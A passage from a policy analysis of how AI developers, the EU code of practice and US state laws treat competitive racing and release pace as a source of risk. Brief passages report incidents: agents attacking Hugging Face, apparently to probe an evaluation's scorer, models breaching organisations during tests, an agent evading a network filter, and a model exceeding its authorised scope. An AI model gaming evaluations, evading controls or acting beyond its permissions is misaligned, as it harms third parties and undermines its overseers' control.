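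Some courts have dealt with a similar excuse. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without its contribution, but in some jurisdictions a court would hold all five liable. It is unclear whether courts would treat AI developers this way, but a company that installed a safeguard and then removed it would struggle to claim that it had not foreseen the danger.

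### Rivals' conduct as an input

Under all these clauses, the company decides what its rivals' actions permit it to do, but it does not have to estimate how its decision will affect what they do next.

Suppose a third company in the example above has 50 million users and causes 0.2 harms per million. When the larger company relaxes to 0.9, the third company uses its own competitor clause to relax to 0.8, and its harms rise from 10 to 40. The larger company's decision has therefore added 93 harms, 63 from its own users and 30 from the third company's. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is broad enough to include those 30, but the clause does not require OpenAI to forecast them.

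Anthropic's July 2026 policy has the same gap in how it handles the speed of AI development. It treats a doubling in the rate of AI progress as a reason for much stronger safeguards, but only if automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. A doubling that came from hiring more people or buying more chips would not count. Anthropic makes this distinction because the threshold is meant to detect AI systems improving themselves in an accelerating loop. But a company's decision to scale up faster could shorten everyone's time to prepare just as much, and the policy has no threshold for that.

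The companies recognise that they influence each other. OpenAI wants to keep its safeguards stronger than its rivals' to avoid a race to the bottom, and Anthropic hopes its example will lead others to adopt better safeguards. But they cite this influence to justify their policies and do not assess it as a possible source of harm, although a company that can lead rivals to improve their safeguards can probably also lead them to rush. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's effort to lead on both capability and safety encourages rivals to race on both.

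Anthropic's policy would need little rewording to cover this. Since July, its regular risk reports have been supposed to address the risks of the company's "models and actions" and have had to include anything else material to the analysis. When Anthropic relies on a comparison with rivals, it must already describe how their models and safeguards compare with its own. It could add an estimate of how its next release would change rivals' launch dates and safeguards, much as OpenAI's forecasters did for GPT-4. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company now plans separate policy proposals on the pace of development, so it may address the subject in a separate document.

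## What the EU code of practice and US state laws ask developers to assess

If racing, release timing and scaling are matters for governance, one would expect laws and official codes to cover them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most detailed of the official rules considered here. Its safety and security chapter names release strategy as a source of risk, but not racing.

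### Who follows the code

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most advanced general-purpose models. Independent experts wrote the code of practice to explain how. Signing is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, and others have to prove it some other way. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft have signed, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

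The Act's rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), a notice from Portugal's trade agency, AICEP, the Commission's AI Office can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for existing ones.

### Risks and their sources

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful people. These closely resemble the risks on the companies' own lists. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the examples they must draw on include concentration of power, which none of the 100 largest companies acknowledged. The examples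 do not include a race between developers.

The AI Act makes it hard to include a race between developers as a systemic risk. It defines a systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the code of practice deals with risks "stemming from the model", whereas a race stems from developers' decisions. But the code defines risk sources much more broadly, in line with the standard definition, and lists 37 of them.

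| Kind of source | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 14 | Offensive hacking; automating AI research |
| Propensities | 10 | Misalignment; colluding with other AI systems |
| Affordances and other sources | 13 | Release and distribution strategies; weak infrastructure security; number of users |

The EU code of practice lists "release and distribution strategies" as a source of systemic risk, and several leading developers have signed it. By contrast, Google DeepMind's four risk areas did not include the launch date.

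The code doesn't define release strategy. Its examples in the section on safety mitigations include limiting access to vetted users and holding back a model's weights at first, which concern who gets a model and in what form. A launch date could also count as part of a strategy, and signatories agree to interpret the code in light of its purpose, so a regulator could argue that it covers a rushed launch. But a company that described only its access rules would probably satisfy the wording. The code's list is not exhaustive, so a company could add competitive pressure, but it doesn't have to.

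A company policy based on the code can omit even release strategy. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template based mainly on the code. Its August 2025 version lists eight affordances for a developer to consider, such as the number of users and a lack of oversight, but leaves out release strategies. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the code.

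Ziosi and colleagues treat companies' neglect of deployment choices as a failure of implementation, meaning that experts broadly agree on what companies should do and companies don't do it consistently. They warn that concentrating on capabilities can hide how choices about access and configuration affect risk in the real world. The code's list has no entry for how a company is organised, which they count as a risk source. The code handles organisation separately, as a mitigation. (Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the chapter, so where the paper and the code agree, they are not independent of each other.)

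### What a release decision leaves on record

Before releasing a model, a signatory to the code must identify and analyse its systemic risks and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the signatory must reduce them and assess the model again before release. The code makes no exception for a company that is losing ground to a rival, so it restricts competitive conduct to the extent that a developer may not release a model it finds too dangerous just to keep up.

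However, each company writes and must justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, which mostly concern what the model can do. Once a model meets the criteria, the company may release it at any time, as under OpenAI's 2024 scorecard.

The signatory must also send the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, what would invalidate that explanation, and how the company decided to proceed. If the developer of the invented coding model had signed the code, and the model were advanced enough to fall under it, the developer would have to describe how it decided to release in April. An honest description would mention the rival's launch. But the code does not require the developer to explain why it chose April over June, or to estimate what it would have gained by waiting.

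Another part of the report comes closer to covering OpenAI's acceleration risk. A signatory must tell the AI Office whether developing or releasing the model will materially change "the systemic risk landscape". On a broad reading, this would include a launch that leads rivals to cut their testing short. But Samwald and colleagues give only technical examples, such as a more efficient design or a method that makes it easier to train across many sites, and they limit the duty to changes that matter for assessing and mitigating risk under the code. A company could report that its new method makes powerful models cheaper to build without mentioning that its launch date will make a competitor hurry.

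The code is more specific about testing time. It requires that evaluators have enough time to design, run and analyse their tests, and gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. In the invented case, the developer tested for two weeks, or ten business days. Testing for 20 business days, or four weeks, would have cut its chance of missing the flaw from 64% to about 41% (0.8⁴), still well above the 17% for the original eight weeks. The 20 days are not a strict minimum, and a company that starts testing early can meet them without moving its launch, but the AI Office can still use the figure to challenge a developer that rushes its tests.

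Outside evaluators must also get adequate time. The code requires signatories to use them unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or a proper search finds nobody qualified. The evaluators must be financially independent of the developer, which may be hard to arrange. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the auditor and set the scope. They also cite work suggesting that such conditions favour quick, quantitative methods over slower investigations, so a developer in a hurry could get a fast audit without asking for one.

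In a few places the code allows companies to move quickly. They don't have to give the AI Office the report before the day of release. If the Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it explains its reasons for proceeding without delay. The public sees less than the Office does, because companies publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may also remove sensitive commercial information, which could easily include a plan to launch a model in competition with a rival.

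### Training larger models

The rule about acceptable risk applies to development as well as release, so a signatory may not keep developing a model whose risks it has found unacceptable. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, interprets the code more broadly, as requiring the complete risk process for every major decision, including a large training run.

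The EU code of practice requires a full risk assessment at least before release and again if something important changes. During development, a company can run lighter tests at points it chooses, such as when training compute reaches a set amount. METR's template suggests testing at each doubling of effective compute. The code therefore affects how often a company checks a growing model, but it doesn't limit how fast the model grows.

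Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached. They must also describe how they plan to develop their current model over the next six months. If several companies moved their estimates earlier at once, the AI Office could notice that the whole field was speeding up. But the code does not require any company to say how much its own plans contributed to the speedup.

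### Who can object inside the company

A signatory must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking systemic risk. The code describes an arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient:

- A board committee oversees how the company manages risk.
- The executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks these create.
- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and has no responsibility for research or products.
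- Someone with the support of an internal audit function reports to the board on whether the system works.

This would fill gaps that Stelling and colleagues found in the companies' frameworks. Separating the monitor from the product team matters most, since people responsible for a product have a strong reason to want it released on time. But companies may choose other arrangements, and even in this one, the code does not specify who can postpone a launch if the risk officer and the head of product disagree.

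The code also requires signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture". Possible signs include staff who can challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and no retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities. A bonus for beating a rival to market would be hard to reconcile with such a culture, but it would not automatically break the code, because these signs are only examples.

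### Comparing a model with its rivals

The code's main rule on comparison differs from the competitor clauses in some safety frameworks. It lets a signatory skip some duties, such as outside evaluation, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and must not create materially different dangers.

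The reference model must have gone through the code's full process or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025, and there must be no reasonable grounds for thinking its risks unacceptable. The signatory also needs inside knowledge of the model, which for another company's model means access to everything needed for a complete assessment, including the weights. A company therefore could not excuse its own model by comparing it with a careless rival's closed model, which would fail the requirements on both risk and access.

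The rule on theft is looser. It exempts a model from all the code's security requirements if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, even if the downloadable model is unsafe. A developer that publishes the weights of a very capable model therefore removes these requirements from every signatory's weaker models. The exemption makes some sense, as does Google DeepMind's similar provision, but the code's examples of a changed risk landscape do not include one company's release lowering the security required of others.

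A rival's model could also affect how a company assesses its own. The code describes the risk from cyberattacks partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers. If a rival's unguarded model has already lowered them, a company might argue that its own model lowers them no further. The code does not specify a baseline, so a company could still apply the reasoning behind a competitor clause through its own criteria for acceptable risk.

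### Reporting an incident

If the attack on the hospital in the invented case counts as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer would have two days from learning of its model's involvement to send a first report. The report would have to cover the chain of events that "directly or indirectly" led to the incident. That wording is broad enough to include the decision to launch in April.

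The later root cause analysis is narrower. It has to describe the model's outputs and what contributed to them, such as the criminal's inputs and any safeguards that failed. A company could fully describe the roundabout phrasing and the missing filter without explaining why it had tested for only two weeks.

Signatories also acknowledge that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the report goes to regulators rather than the public. This makes it somewhat less risky for a company to be frank about its launch date, though a lawyer might still advise against it.

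### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents.

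The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This covers the developer's own conduct, but only if the incident involves the model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A hurried launch counts only if it makes such an incident more likely.

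SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. According to the bill digest on CalMatters, a company's framework must describe, among other things, how the company approaches incorporating international standards and industry best practice. If industry practice is to omit racing from lists of risks, a framework that follows it will omit racing too.

Employees may be the people most likely to reveal that a company has cut corners. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the California Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 protects safety staff who reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. A tester who reported that managers had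 skipped tests for weapons risks to beat a rival's launch would have a good claim to protection, and a much stronger one than a tester who warned that the launch would push rivals to skip their own tests.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its main duties do not yet apply in December 2026. It also relies on published safety protocols and on incident reports, which developers will have to file within 72 hours.

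### What no developer has to assess

Some of these rules apply to competitive conduct. A signatory to the EU code has to justify a release, allow time for testing and stop development if it judges the risks unacceptable. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish its approach to managing risk and protect certain employees who object. But neither the code nor SB 53 expressly requires a company to assess whether it should enter a race, whether a later launch would be safer, or how its plans will affect its rivals' safety.

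In the earlier example of a race between two developers, one speeds up, the other follows, and the risk from each one's system rises from 5% to 15%. Under the code, each developer would assess the 15% risk from its own model. The first would not clearly have to report that it had also tripled the risk from its rival's model, and the rival would not have to say who had sped up first.

The rules cover much of what a company does with a model it has decided to build, but very little of the decision to race. This is a problem for the argument that developers leave racing out because governance deals with it. Independent experts drafted the EU code and also left racing out, probably in part because the AI Act had defined systemic risk as something that comes from a model. This is some evidence that the companies' interests alone don't explain the omission. Companies may have influenced the drafting,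 but a legal definition centred on models would have produced much the same gap anyway.

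## Company essays, letters and pauses that name the pace of development as a danger

The people who run AI companies have written far more about racing elsewhere than in their risk lists, including in a charter, blog posts and long essays. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also both held back work on their most capable models. Developers are therefore not silent about racing, but most of their statements commit them to little or nothing about their own pace.

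### Two early warnings

In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI worried that AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

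This is a real promise about competitive conduct, but OpenAI would itself judge the rival's values and chances, and the suggested trigger works badly in a close race. Suppose three careful rivals each have an independent 40% chance of building AGI within two years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, but no single rival's chance exceeds 50%, so OpenAI could keep competing with all three. The Charter also includes a reason to keep up with the leaders, because OpenAI thought advocacy alone would not be enough and it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence.

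OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited this promise as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. Another part was the cap it then had on shareholders' returns. Without a cap, OpenAI wrote, it might have an incentive to pursue unlimited profit and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". Here the company did name its own commercial motive as a possible cause of catastrophe. It did so while explaining how it was organised, which is where one would expect to find such a statement if the division-of-labour explanation is right.

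Anthropic gave an early, more general warning in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), which said that rapid progress might set off "competitive races that could lead corporations or nations to deploy untrustworthy AI systems". The sentence comes under the point that nobody knows how to train AI systems to behave well, so racing appears as a reason companies might deploy badly trained ones. "Corporations" could include Anthropic, but the passage doesn't name it.

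In *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on the document, Matuschak objected that it left out the incentives of the founders, funders, employees and the organisation itself, all of which he thought would face enormous pressure to speed up. He also wanted to know how Anthropic's actions would affect other labs. Anthropic had probably considered this, since it had by then held back an early version of its chatbot, Claude, but a reader of the warning about races could not tell what it had concluded.

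### Companies as a danger, in January 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seemed to go much further in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that after several kinds of government, "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". He called this somewhat awkward for someone in his position to say.

Amodei's essay sorts the dangers of powerful AI into five groups: AI systems that act against people, people who use AI for mass destruction, people who use it to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very fast progress. AI companies appear in the third group, because they might seize power rather than because they are racing. Amodei ranks them fourth in that group, behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He points out that AI companies have data centres,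 expertise and daily contact with a huge number of users, and that one of them could use its products to brainwash its customers.

His remedies fit that danger. Companies might promise not to build or stockpile military hardware in private, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to turn their products into propaganda. A company could keep all these promises without slowing its AI development. Some readers may have missed this distinction because Tom's Guide's *Anthropic's CEO just warned everyone that the next big AI risk* introduced the passage as a warning about companies "racing to build and deploy AI systems" before describing their power.

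Amodei discusses racing in a different part of the essay, on defences against AI systems that act on their own. He expects the commercial race to intensify and make it harder for companies to concentrate on those risks. He worries most about the least responsible companies, and says some have been disturbingly negligent about sexualised content involving children. He presents Anthropic as a company that puts work into system cards when it could have pursued "maximal commercial advantage". In his account, Anthropic is a careful company under pressure from a race it does little to cause.

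Amodei saw legislation as the only solution and wanted to begin with transparency laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, both of which Anthropic had supported. He hoped they would produce evidence for stronger rules later. But SB 53 doesn't require companies to assess their part in a race, so it is unlikely to produce much evidence about racing.

Several of the problems in the essay come from speed. Workers may lose their jobs faster than they can retrain, and a century of scientific progress may arrive in a decade. Amodei mostly describes this speed as a property of the technology, as Google DeepMind's researchers did. He also argues that an authoritarian country must not be the first to have AI that can design its own successors, which gives democracies a reason to hurry.

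### The call to slow down

By September, leaders at both OpenAI and Anthropic were describing speed as a choice. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That includes OpenAI, so he was in effect saying that his own company would soon be scaling irresponsibly unless it slowed down.

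On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His first reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and that this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

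In 2023 he had rejected calls for a slowdown because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Now there was plenty to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei lists loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption as risks, and says a commercially driven race to the bottom can make them worse. That is a sensible way to describe a source of risk, but a team working through his list would find no entry for racing to assess.

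The essay proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step.

Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, explains that the evaluators would check whether a company follows the safety practices it claims to follow. They would not control how fast it develops models, so a company could give them full access and still train its next model as quickly as before. The access could still affect racing, because evaluators inside the company could convince rivals that its restraint was real. Zvi doubts that the labs have delivered everything they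 promised, since they also have trade secrets to protect.

The limits on speed come in the later steps, which need the agreement of rivals or governments. Amodei says a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. He may be right to wait for others, since slowing down alone did little in the earlier two-developer example. But in its September essay, Anthropic committed to being monitored and left its pace of development to later negotiations.

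### Who agreed, and who did not

Some employees at AI companies had backed the idea before Amodei did, in a July letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which he linked to where he introduced his plan. Some of the bluntest criticism came from people who left. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that week, warning that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Joe Benton, who had left the company's safety team, said that AI companies were underinvesting in safety.

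Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan in his reply, and Musk named no policy.

Two days later Altman explained what he meant in posts that Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) quotes at length. He wrote that progress should be slower than it could be but should not stop, and that American competitive pressure did not excuse recklessness or letting capabilities get ahead of alignment. He saw two ways for AI to go very badly: loss of control, and too much power in the hands of one person or company. As in Amodei's essay, racing could contribute to these dangers but was not listed as one.

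Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed with the call for a common slowdown. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he implied it was unnecessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. If he meant that a company can manage its own release dates, he has a point, and it counts against leaving those dates to governments or industry agreements. But it does not address the worry that a company that delays will fall behind one that doesn't.

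Governments were less receptive to the plan than rival companies were. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. The White House later supported something like embedded evaluators in a voluntary accord. But companies can handle the technology and leave the race to governments only if governments are willing to manage it, which Trump had declined to do.

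### What the companies held back

OpenAI and Anthropic also acted. Axios reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the attack on Hugging Face. In August the company stopped reinforcement learning (training based on rewards) for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

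Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), it then dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. In November it announced a delay to its next model, moving the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones.

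By Imbrie and colleagues' standard for costly signals, these pauses are better evidence than essays, but it is hard to say how much better. OpenAI wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gave no figure, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much work a company stopped or whether the pause will delay its next model.

OpenAI's pauses followed alarming behaviour by its models, so they show that the company would stop when something had gone wrong, but not that it considered its ordinary pace a danger. Anthropic's November delay is a clearer case of a company treating its pace as a danger, because Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

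That delay is also a rare example of what waiting can achieve. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If Anthropic had kept to its schedule, it would presumably have begun training with many of those issues still in place. But the number doesn't show how serious the issues were, and Anthropic might have found them without a delay if it had moved the same people sooner.

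### What the companies gave as causes

The explanations of the summer's incidents mostly concern the models and the tests. METR, which investigated the agents' attack on Hugging Face, thought it was mainly an attempt to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Press accounts attribute OpenAI's September pause to the actions of agents but disagree about which actions. The Press Trust of India named an agent that had evaded a network filter during training, and the Associated Press named agents that had probed US government websites.

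An outsider can't tell from these explanations whether anyone was in a hurry. An analyst using the fishbone method would next ask how many people worked on a misconfigured test and how much time they had. It might turn out that nobody was rushed, since careful teams make mistakes too.

Amodei argues, according to The Indian Express, that pacing development would help labs achieve "operational excellence" and leave more time for testing. If more time would improve a company's operations, its present schedule is presumably making them worse than they could be, which could contribute to operational failures such as a misconfigured test.

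In the September essay, however, he attributes the Hugging Face incident to the agents' behavior. He compares them to a fanatical collective and warns of a swarm that is equally misaligned but more capable. He also asks every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it, because similar things had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. This is useful advice and generous to a competitor, but it shifts attention from OpenAI's decisions to a failing that all the companies share.

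### Two essays on 30 November

Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders both returned to the subject on 30 November, a few hours apart. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. He described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a careful company sets an example that others copy. For instance, he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

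Amodei then admitted a tension in Anthropic's strategy, which works better for the leading company even though "being ahead also accelerates the field". This is close to what OpenAI called acceleration risk in 2023, though OpenAI was writing about one launch rather than a company's whole strategy. None of Anthropic's other statements discussed here comes as close to naming its own competitive conduct as a source of risk.

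OpenAI had asked forecasters about the effect of its launch. Amodei relies on his own judgement that Anthropic has made many mistakes but its record supports the strategy. He is comparing against a world without Anthropic, and that comparison can leave out a better option. He accepts in a footnote that a company can influence others for the better without being in the lead, though less powerfully.

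Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe without Anthropic would be 10%. If Anthropic leads, its example lowers the risk by 3 percentage points and the faster race raises it by 2, which leaves 9%. If it follows closely behind, its example lowers the risk by 2.5 points and the race raises it by 0.5, which leaves 8%. Anthropic could truthfully say that by leading it had made the world safer than if it had never existed, even though following would have been safer still. With other numbers leading would be safer, so a company would have to estimate both effects to know which option is better.

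Amodei also proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit would bar a developer, for 60 to 90 days, from using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Anthropic has begun with 14 days, "as an experiment" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). During that time it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable.

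Häggström had earlier compared the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had understood Amodei to be proposing 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. He also supposes that Anthropic may need six more generations of Claude to reach the most dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 under the proposed law.

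The real delay would be shorter than that, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Suppose the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one triples it. In 14 days with the old model, the company does as much research as it would in about nine days with the new one, so the wait sets it back by less than five days. Under the same assumptions, a 90-day wait would set it back by 30 days.

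Amodei says that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting immediately on the next one, and it also gives people some time to look for faults before the model's work spreads into its successor. Fourteen days is still short for that search, since it includes ten working days, half of what the EU code gives as an example of adequate time for most evaluations. Amodei has said Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

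OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president Greg Brockman, puts more weight on how far AI should go. They propose limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become, and they want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold of capability. They present racing mainly as something that puts cautious developers at a disadvantage. They write that OpenAI makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards, and they give the September pause as an example. They do not discuss how OpenAI's own releases affect those labs' standards.

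They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations, so a lower number is better. OpenAI has decided to publish how its perplexity has changed over time, although competitors could learn from it. By Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning, such openness makes restraint easier, so this is a useful step if others follow.

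Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki himself called perplexity hard to compare between labs, and that it misses the gains from techniques like step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so nobody else can check them. The article adds that OpenAI's proposal does not specify the first limit, who would verify it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Amodei's proposal is stricter on enforcement, because public agencies or licensed outsiders could block a model's training or deployment.

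OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Each company would decide for itself whether its condition had been met. Zvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out that he was wrong.

### From essays to a category of risk

A company makes its own pace a formal risk when it lists that pace among its risks, assesses it regularly and puts somebody in charge of it. No company does this in these essays or statements, though the more recent ones come closer.

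| Document | Race in general | The company's own part | Duty concerning pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Named as a danger | Implied by its promise to stop competing | Help a careful rival that is close to AGI; OpenAI judges when |
| Anthropic's *Core Views*, 2023 | Named as a danger | Not singled out | None |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Makes safety work harder | Companies named as possible seizers of power | None |
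| Amodei, September 2026 | Makes other risks worse | Anthropic included among companies whose AI speeds up AI research | Admit evaluators; no limit on speed |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Named as a danger | Being ahead "accelerates the field" | 14-day wait, as an experiment |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Puts cautious companies at a disadvantage | Presented as a company that paid for its caution | None until labs agree on standards |

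Amodei writes that Anthropic hopes to formalise its recent steps over time, and the company has said it will publish more on pacing in January 2027. Zvi notes that Anthropic has a compliance framework, written for SB 53, that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A promise in one would not necessarily appear in the other, so Anthropic would have to choose which document to put its formal commitments in.

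Anthropic already has most of what it would need to list its own pace of development as a risk. Its policy, for example, includes a threshold for a doubling in the rate of AI progress. According to Global News, METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If METR and the policy measure the same thing, the company is close to that threshold.

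The policy treats that doubling as something the models cause, but Anthropic decides how much of its research to give them and how soon after training. The 14-day wait limits that decision. If Anthropic wrote the wait into its policy, had METR measure the effect and made the officer responsible for the policy answer for any exceptions, at least one part of its own pace would be assessed, and someone would be accountable for it.

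## Whether the omission serves the companies' interests

By late 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both written that AI development was moving too fast, yet neither company had put its own pace on its list of risks. An obvious suspicion is that listing it would be bad for business. Many critics accuse AI companies of putting business first, but few have looked closely at the lists.

### What the critics have said

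Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, says of the AI companies, "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place" (Axios, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026). He argues that they stalled broad regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. *The Compendium*, in which Leahy, Alfour and colleagues argue that AGI could cause human extinction, says the companies racing to build it have "co-opted" many safety and governance efforts. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, complains that the industry uses the need to race as "a shield against regulation".

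If these charges about lobbying and conduct are true, the companies have a motive not to mention their own racing. But a company could fight every regulation and still publish a complete list of risks, or support regulation and leave risks off its list. *Artificial Guarantees*, the campaign group ControlAI's collection of broken promises by AI companies, sets Dario Amodei's warnings of large-scale destruction beside Anthropic's lobbying against the enforcement of safety standards in California. Anthropic has since supported California's SB 53, but it has not added its own racing to its list.

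*The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, comes closer to explaining the omission. It argues that talk of AGI adds "a veneer of inevitability" by suggesting that if one company doesn't build it, another will. Anyone who believes the race will continue whatever one company does has no reason to list that company's decisions as a source of risk.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of AI Now discuss risk thresholds, the levels of danger a society will put up with. They write that the first risk analyses of nuclear systems fixed thresholds that society came to accept, while nobody has yet agreed on any for AI. They object that technologists are setting them instead. In its summary, the AI Now Institute adds that safety efforts led mainly by people in the industry are weakening older safety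 protocols. A similar objection applies to lists of risks, because whoever writes one decides what counts as a danger.

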